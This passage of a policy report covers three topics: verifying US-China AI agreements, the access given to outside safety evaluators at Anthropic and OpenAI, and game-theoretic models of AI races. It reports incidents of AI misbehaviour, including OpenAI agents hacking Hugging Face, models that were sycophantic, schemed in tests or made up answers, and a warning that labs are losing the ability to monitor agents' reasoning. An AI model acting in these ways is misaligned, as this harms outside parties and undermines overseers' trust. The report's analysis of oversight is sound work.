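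The most private method is a zero-knowledge proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) builds on interactive proofs, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a claim is true. The prover will very probably succeed if the claim is true and has only a small chance if it is false. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. A research group could use one to show that a published conclusion follows from medical records without releasing them.

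These proofs still take too much computation to be practical for large AI models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls the amount prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. That estimate covers running a finished model, and proving how a developer trained one would take far more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, but the prover must reveal some of the values computed inside the model, which disclose something about the model itself.

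Until zero-knowledge proofs improve, Cankaya would use a sealed computer with no outside connection. The operator would enter the randomly chosen records, and the computer would release only an answer in an agreed format. *If you can't trust then verify*, a lay explanation of a similar system, describes an auditing computer that can run any analysis on a small sample of records. If the sample passes its checks, the computer outputs only a signed message confirming that the work was within the treaty and that the recorded inputs reproduce the recorded output.

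During training, the operator could save copies of the model at intervals and log the data used between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a verifier could replay part of the run and check whether it turns one saved copy into the next. If the replay ran inside a sealed computer, the rival would not have to see either copy. This would verify only recorded work, so to show that a data centre did no other training, the operator would also have to account for all of the centre's computing time.

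Even a yes-or-no answer discloses some information. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in a protected part of a computer, examines private files and answers true-or-false questions about them. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, so the system limits the number of questions. This caps what a malicious verifier can extract at about 80 bits per session, enough for about ten characters of ordinary text.

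Nobody could copy a large model from 80 bits, but a few well-chosen answers could be damaging. Twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one number among about a million, so a rival could use a quarter of its allowance to learn precisely how many chips a military site has. The limit applies only to a single session, so a rival could combine answers from many. Both sides would therefore have to agree on which questions to allow as well as how many. The auditor could also make mistakes, since its judgment depends on how capable the AI model is.

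Daley cites another project that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He considers its method useful but does not think the project shows that a complete monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

### How much checking is enough

A verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. Suppose one record in 10,000 comes from forbidden work and the verifier checks 30,000 at random. The chance of missing every forbidden record is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million is forbidden, that chance falls to 3 per cent. In the worked example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a 14 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Sampling can therefore deter large violations with little disclosure, but it may miss small ones,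 and the parties have to decide how much those would matter.

Cankaya expects this to work against a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because such a state has to avoid every layer of detection every time. An openly hostile state can keep attacking after it has been caught. But a state can practise on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the methods that work reliably.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of checks grows. If honest hardware produced a mismatch once in ten million checks and the system made a million checks a day, it would raise a false alarm every ten days on average. If the verifier treated each one as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it dismissed them all as faults, a party that cheated could also blame a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common faults and agree in advance on how to investigate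 a mismatch.

Some mismatches come from rounding, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different results. An operator could hide a message in these differences or blame them when a check fails. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this by making a repeated calculation match the original exactly, so any remaining difference would be harder to blame on rounding.

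If the records still left doubts, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit in which inspectors could settle the question while the host shielded unrelated equipment and data. This step would expose the most, and it might also come too late, because the operator could copy the model elsewhere if the run finished before inspectors arrived. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in stages, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other country's market.

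*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory to resolve a doubt about compliance. The draft would also give the American and Chinese governments all the information the treaty's technical body received, including monitoring data and inspection results. Each government could then reach its own judgment without having to trust the body's conclusions. But this would satisfy Daley's requirement only if monitors removed unrelated secrets before reporting anything.

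### Distrust of the device

A government might agree to what a monitor is supposed to measure and still suspect that it does something else. A chip from a rival's factory could contain a hidden function that sends out secrets or lets the rival switch the chip off. If the inspected country supplied the chip instead, the verifier would have to worry that the chip reported false results.

One proposal is to put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chips, where it would count their computing and produce records that others could verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the proposal's developers recommend open-source designs, so that anyone can inspect the logic. Cankaya objects that nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no malicious additions. Publishing the design would therefore not show that the factory had followed it. He also thinks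 rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist their own or foreign governments.

He proposes avoiding any chip that both countries have to trust. A passive splitter, a simple optical part with no software, would send a copy of the light in a cable to a tap. Several simple devices from different supply chains could compute the same hashes, so each country could rely on its own equipment and compare the results. The operator would also receive a copy of everything a tap sent out. If a rival had programmed the tap to smuggle secrets in its reports, the operator could detect this by computing the hashes itself and comparing them with the reports.

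The two sides would also have to choose random samples without letting either control the choice. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers. In a simple version, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the two numbers together determine the result. Neither side can then steer the check towards a valuable secret or away from a violation.

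This approach replaces trust in one complicated chip with trust in many simpler precautions. It still needs guards, sensors and occasional inspections to ensure that nobody has moved a cable or replaced a device. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and wants operators to be able to add it to existing data centres within weeks or months. He presents the design as a draft for other specialists to criticise, and nobody has shown that a complete system can meet these goals.

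*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a longer timetable. It estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install narrow-purpose devices in the data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse confidential evidence. The prospects are worse for AI in mobile equipment such as weapons, because detailed checks face severe political obstacles.

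Better devices also don't settle who is right when something goes wrong. *Auditor in a box* separates the technical problem of securing a sealed auditor from the problem of agreeing on what it should do and how to handle its errors. The second problem arises even when a friendly company invites an evaluator such as METR, and rivals could still disagree about a perfectly secure auditor's instructions.

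Daley and Cankaya also disagree about how much evidence to collect. Daley concentrates on large training runs, which can provide a warning before anyone uses the model. Cankaya thinks totals, such as the amount of computing used for training, would reveal too little about compliance with more detailed rules, such as bans on particular uses of AI. He wants evidence that can identify every computation, though the rival would see only hashes and agreed answers.

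Which of them is right depends on the agreement. Records of large runs may be enough for mutual warning, and governments could introduce them with less intrusive equipment. A ban on secretly using an approved model for cyberattacks would need something closer to Cankaya's system. Some hardware proposals go further and let a large training run start only after every party has cryptographically signed it. That would give each rival a veto, so a state that refuses to be bound would probably reject such a proposal, however little the hardware disclosed.

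### Which safety research rivals can share

Researchers, preferably from both countries, have to develop such devices before either side relies on them. Bucknall and colleagues favour research on verification and shared protocols, after assessing four areas of technical AI safety against the four risks of working with a rival.

| Area | Main difficulty | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | A partner may learn about sensitive hardware or plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Open development, rewards for finding flaws, and checks limited to agreed claims |
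| Shared protocols and best practice | A country may promote standards that favour its own companies | A focus on knowledge both sides already have |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner may use common computing power for harmful systems or tamper with it | Sharing high-level testing software instead of sensitive national systems |
| Evaluation of models | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities may also help a rival improve its own | Testing less sensitive problems, such as false or biased content |

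Verification discloses less because much of the work consists of confirming a claim that someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing a training run used does not make the resulting model more capable. Members of the Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what monitoring could reveal by using certified cameras and other sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance. Some verification methods could still uncover properties of a model that its developer didn't know about, and those methods would carry more risk.

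Protocols disclose little because they mostly contain what both sides already know. They might define an AI incident or specify when a developer should report one. Developing them need not give a rival access to a model, but it can still become political, since governments and companies have used international standards to advance their own interests.

Evaluation is harder partly because a test needs to find the most a model can do. Asking language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and developers later used the same method to improve products. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluations and see less danger in tests on non-sensitive subjects.

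Their ranking rests on judgment about technical risks, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. A protocol may be safe to write together because it requires little of anyone. The case for joint verification research is stronger, because each side has more reason to trust a method that its own experts helped design and tried to break.

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. The two governments have collaborated much less.

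### What American and Chinese experts propose

In September 2026, two participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals for reducing military risks from AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or independently attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems, and creating a military hotline for AI incidents.

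The proposals had no official endorsement, but they would require little disclosure. A government using a hotline decides what to tell its rival, and a promise to keep humans in charge doesn't require the government to open its data centres to inspection. For the same reason, the rival would struggle to check that promise. Records of training runs could not show whether an officer had really approved a cyberattack or had just accepted the machine's recommendation.

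Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control." Without one, the two governments could make the same promise while allowing their machines very different amounts of freedom. Monitors also could not look for violations until the parties agreed on what counts as one.

Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how to turn such goals into checkable claims. The team, which included Chinese and Western researchers, discussed verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and found that some methods were more mature than others. They called for further research and testing, involving governments and AI companies, to identify arrangements that both countries could accept.

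## Trade secrets and outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies face a commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off, because evaluators may learn how to copy their products. To find out whether training has taught a model to deceive people, an evaluator has to see which behaviour the company rewarded and which data it used. A competitor would value the same information, and an evaluator who later joined that competitor could pass it on from memory.

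Companies also have financial and legal reasons to be wary of outside evaluators. A damaging finding could lower the price of a share sale, and Reuters describes the leading AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings. In public the companies talk about trade secrets, not share prices, so it is hard to tell how much this worries them. A report by outsiders who had read a company's internal records could also be useful evidence against it in a lawsuit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

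Testing can also delay a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology. The two agreed on five business days and SecureBio got four, although under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Embedded evaluators ease this problem because they can work while the company is still training the model. But they see much more than outside testers of a finished model do, so the company has to disclose more in order to save that time.

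### Four powers of an evaluator

An evaluator may be allowed to see a company's records, test its models, publish findings, or stop a release, and companies grant these powers separately. In 2025 Anthropic mainly gave METR access to information. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees for a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

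Several companies went further in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant let METR test its most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored these models, but each company decided which non-public facts METR could publish.

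Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose describing an evaluator's access by which model it can reach, what information it receives and how much time it has. They find that evaluators often have too little access in all three respects. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a company can claim that almost any level of access is appropriate.

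Companies are more willing to let outside evaluators see and test their systems than to let them stop a release, because a confidentiality agreement can keep what evaluators learn from leaving the company. The power to stop a release would limit a company's freedom to act, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included it in the terms they announced in autumn 2026. An evaluator that can publish its findings still has some influence over a release, since customers, regulators and courts may react to them. It has much less influence if the company can delay the report until after the launch.

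### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called this the first exercise of its kind. The models were already public, and each company tested them through an API, which lets a program send a model questions and receive its answers. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

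Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem before answering, to be at least as well aligned with people's intentions as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly how they responded to requests for help with misuse. It also found that both companies' models were sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too easily.

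OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were generally good at following the right instructions when a developer's conflicted with a user's, but less good at resisting jailbreaks. They did especially well on some tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, and especially badly on others.

The models differed most on questions they could not answer reliably. iAfrica reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 per cent of questions when unsure, while o3 and o4-mini attempted far more and made up more false answers. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance was probably between the two.

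Each company had a commercial interest in finding fault with the other. The results are more credible because Anthropic nonetheless rated two of OpenAI's models at least as highly as its own, and Zaremba said that OpenAI's models should refuse more often. The exercise also carried little commercial risk, because by the time the companies published, both had released newer models (GPT-5 and Opus 4.1) that they said improved on the ones tested.

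The two companies let each other test their models and publish the results, but they revealed very little else, and neither learned how the other trained its models. Even so, Anthropic separately withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. A rival can learn from a model's answers alone, as the dispute over distillation shows, so a company that lets a competitor test its model has to trust the competitor not to use the answers for anything else. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, still hoped that such tests would become a "regular practice".

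### From pledge to contract

Independent evaluators sell no competing model, so it is easier for AI companies to show them more. On 12 September 2026, in the essay that called for a slower industry, Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic's offices. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) says Amodei offered them desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. Evaluators could publish their key findings without editorial control and reveal what access they had not received. Altman supported the plan within hours and promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ough suggests that the pledge might last because it could discourage legislators from intervening.

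OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to CNA. They could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they worked on stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it removed.

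Researchers from the same two organisations also investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much to read that they gave much of it to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt that the investigation was complete.

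In September, soon after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic appointed its first outside evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. The same month, evaluators published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, in which they asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

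Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised the opposite three weeks earlier. The companies feared leaks through the reports as well as through embedded staff. One of the two people said the parties were discussing whether company employees should watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw one type of contract the companies already used, which barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

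Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, which partly confirmed the description. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would remove confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions, which they could not do independently in its summer pilot.

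On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise, but only for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is in the third, with access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

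Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues who study the same risks. Customer data and legally privileged documents are off limits. Model architecture is also off limits because the evaluators may work for other companies too, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details anyway when it sees a strong enough reason.

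Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams with rotating staff, while six researchers with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. According to METR's list of its work, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. METR had published similar reviews before the agreement, so these alone cannot show how much the new access has added.

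### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also reports Balesni's account that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked its intellectual property, and denied leaking anything. Wang warned the remaining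 staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three of the safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed to have uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

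OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke the rules or the company used them as a pretext. The effect on evaluators may be similar in either case. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators rely on employees to point out problems they would not know to look for, and employees will be less willing to do so if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired.

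### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Under the agreements, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and correct them during training.

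OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, copies of models saved during training, and discussions with the staff responsible, depending on the task. The table compares Apollo's terms with those Anthropic gave METR. These terms are the closest match because Apollo and METR are each sending a team of six.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
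|---|---|---|
| **See** | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, privileged documents and model architecture | Selected records and data, which OpenAI may withhold for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| **Talk to staff** | Employees may share information as they would with colleagues | Only employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
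| **Test** | Can assess models using internal tools | Can test selected public and unreleased models during a four-month project |
| **Publish** | No company veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| **Challenge redactions** | Can dispute them in public without revealing what the company removed | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

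Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

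Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team. It also cited a footnote in which OpenAI said METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

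OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise. The published terms support him on both points. Access to training records and unreleased models lets Apollo investigate questions that testing a finished product cannot answer. But Apollo needs permission to message OpenAI staff, which an ordinary employee usually does not. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the voluntary White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

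### What the terms cost in independence

Redaction rules let a company protect a secret without suppressing the whole finding. They do little harm to the evaluator's work if the company defines in advance what it may remove, and if the evaluator has seen the full text and can tell readers when a cut misleads them. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report this way in March. It judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's interests with the public's, and whether they were material (METR, 2026). Readers could not see the missing passages, but they had an outsider's opinion of them.

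The hardest disputes arise when a trade secret is also evidence of a risk. If a company's reward for fast work taught a model to hide its mistakes, the company might call the reward a trade secret, but a report that left it out could not explain the danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from employees' statements. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over testimony against it. OpenAI cannot always hide its use of this control, because Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that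 limits Apollo's conclusions.

A company that accompanies outside evaluators and issues their devices can be fairly sure that nobody copies its files. But employees may say less when a manager or minder is present, and lists of approved staff have much the same effect. In October, METR asked for private interviews with employees, which would help them speak somewhat more openly. A company could still keep its files on its own machines during such interviews, so it can remove this problem without giving up much protection against theft.

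Banning evaluators from working for rivals helps protect the secrets they remember, which no device can erase. But few organisations can do these evaluations. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), so the six at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its staff. Exclusive teams of that size at four companies would take up about half. Evaluators who see only one company also have less basis for judging whether its practices are unusually risky.

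Anthropic's solution is milder. METR as an organisation can also assess OpenAI, but METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets while keeping an experienced evaluator available to competitors. However, it makes METR less able to check one company's claims against what it has learned at another, and METR must usually work without details of the model's architecture.

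The evaluators also hold back for reasons outside their contracts. A company that can decline to invite an evaluator back has influence over the evaluator's reports, even without the right to edit them. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but acknowledged that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

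### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so it has two reasons to avoid offending Anthropic. According to NPR, the two companies did not address this possible conflict of interest in their press releases. Anthropic conceded in its September announcement, quoted by CNBC, that there is no settled system for funding evaluators. It said the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

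METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, although the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August, METR announced funding commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It could therefore lose a company's goodwill and still fund its work. But it has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with their developers.

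Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer would show some independence, but if Goodfire helps correct a model during training, it may later have to judge its own work.

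Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Pooled funding would help because no single company could cut off the money, but a company could still withdraw an evaluator's access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluation, and specifying how extensive it must be, would change this.

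## Fear of being the only one to hold back

An AI company may trust evaluators to keep its secrets and still refuse to slow down, because it expects its competitors to carry on. A government can have the same worry about a rival state.

In the trust dilemma, each side values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a joint race at 2 and holding back alone at 0. A side with these preferences therefore holds back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least two thirds.

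That is a demanding condition, because *p* must account for every reason the rival might race. If Washington sees a 40 per cent chance that Beijing would rather win alone than share in restraint, *p* can be at most 60 per cent, and Washington races even though it would prefer that neither side did.

Companies have more rivals to worry about than states do. If a company has five competitors and each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A company that thinks one defector would ruin the agreement will race, even though it largely trusts each competitor.

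### What detection changes

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone yields 5, so no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the other side catches cheating in time and races too, leaving both with 2, then racing alone yields 5 or 2, an average of 3.5, and holding back alone yields 0 or 2, an average of 1. With *p* as the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 1.5*p*. Restraint becomes worthwhile once *p* reaches two thirds, exactly as in the trust dilemma, so detection has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

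| Chance that cheating is caught in time | Racing alone pays | Holding back alone pays | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | No level is enough |
| 25% | 4.25 | 0.5 | No level is enough |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 75% | 2.75 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11% |

With these payoffs, detection makes no difference until the chance of catching a cheat exceeds one third. Above that, each increase in the chance reduces the need for trust, because detection both lowers the gain from cheating and protects the side that kept its word. In a game that is already a trust dilemma, a 50 per cent chance of detection reduces the confidence each side needs in the other's cooperation from 67 per cent to 40 per cent.

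All of this depends on catching a rival that cheats before it gains a lasting lead. The rival also has to know that it would probably be caught. Secret surveillance methods make a government safer when it holds back, but they don't make a rival that is unaware of them any less tempted to cheat.

Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in the first round. If the other side then races in every later round, the cheat loses 2 each time. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the cheat values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, therefore expect companies that deal with each other repeatedly to cooperate more easily than a single encounter would suggest. They add that very rapid progress in AI could remove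 this advantage, because the first round might decide the outcome.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team, like a real developer, can choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

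A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest case has *n* teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds the same small amount of risk to a race it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

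s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

The next table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to three races with μ at 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
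|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes these races more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners on safety would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the hostility between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

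Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when hostility is low and risk-taking counts for a lot. But Armstrong and colleagues found that hostility always raised the risk.

### When knowing more about a rival helps

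In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their race between two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *k* is each state's capability minus its safety. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

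Public information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information reduces the danger overall unless small leads are very decisive. In one of their simulations, it increased the danger once *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is, rose above 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

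Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check the claim, believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union 4. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 publicly demonstrated what the Soviet Union could do and sped up the American space programme, which put up its own satellite four months later. These examples do not test the theory, because the researchers chose them to fit its categories.

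Leads in AI have so far lasted months and have not been decisive, which suggests that openness about progress does more good than harm. That could change if AI begins to automate its own development and a small lead grows quickly. Both models also concern knowing how capable a rival is, not knowing whether it is keeping a promise. If monitoring confirmed that each side was keeping to a limit on training without revealing how good its model was, both would get the assurance they need without learning how close the race is.

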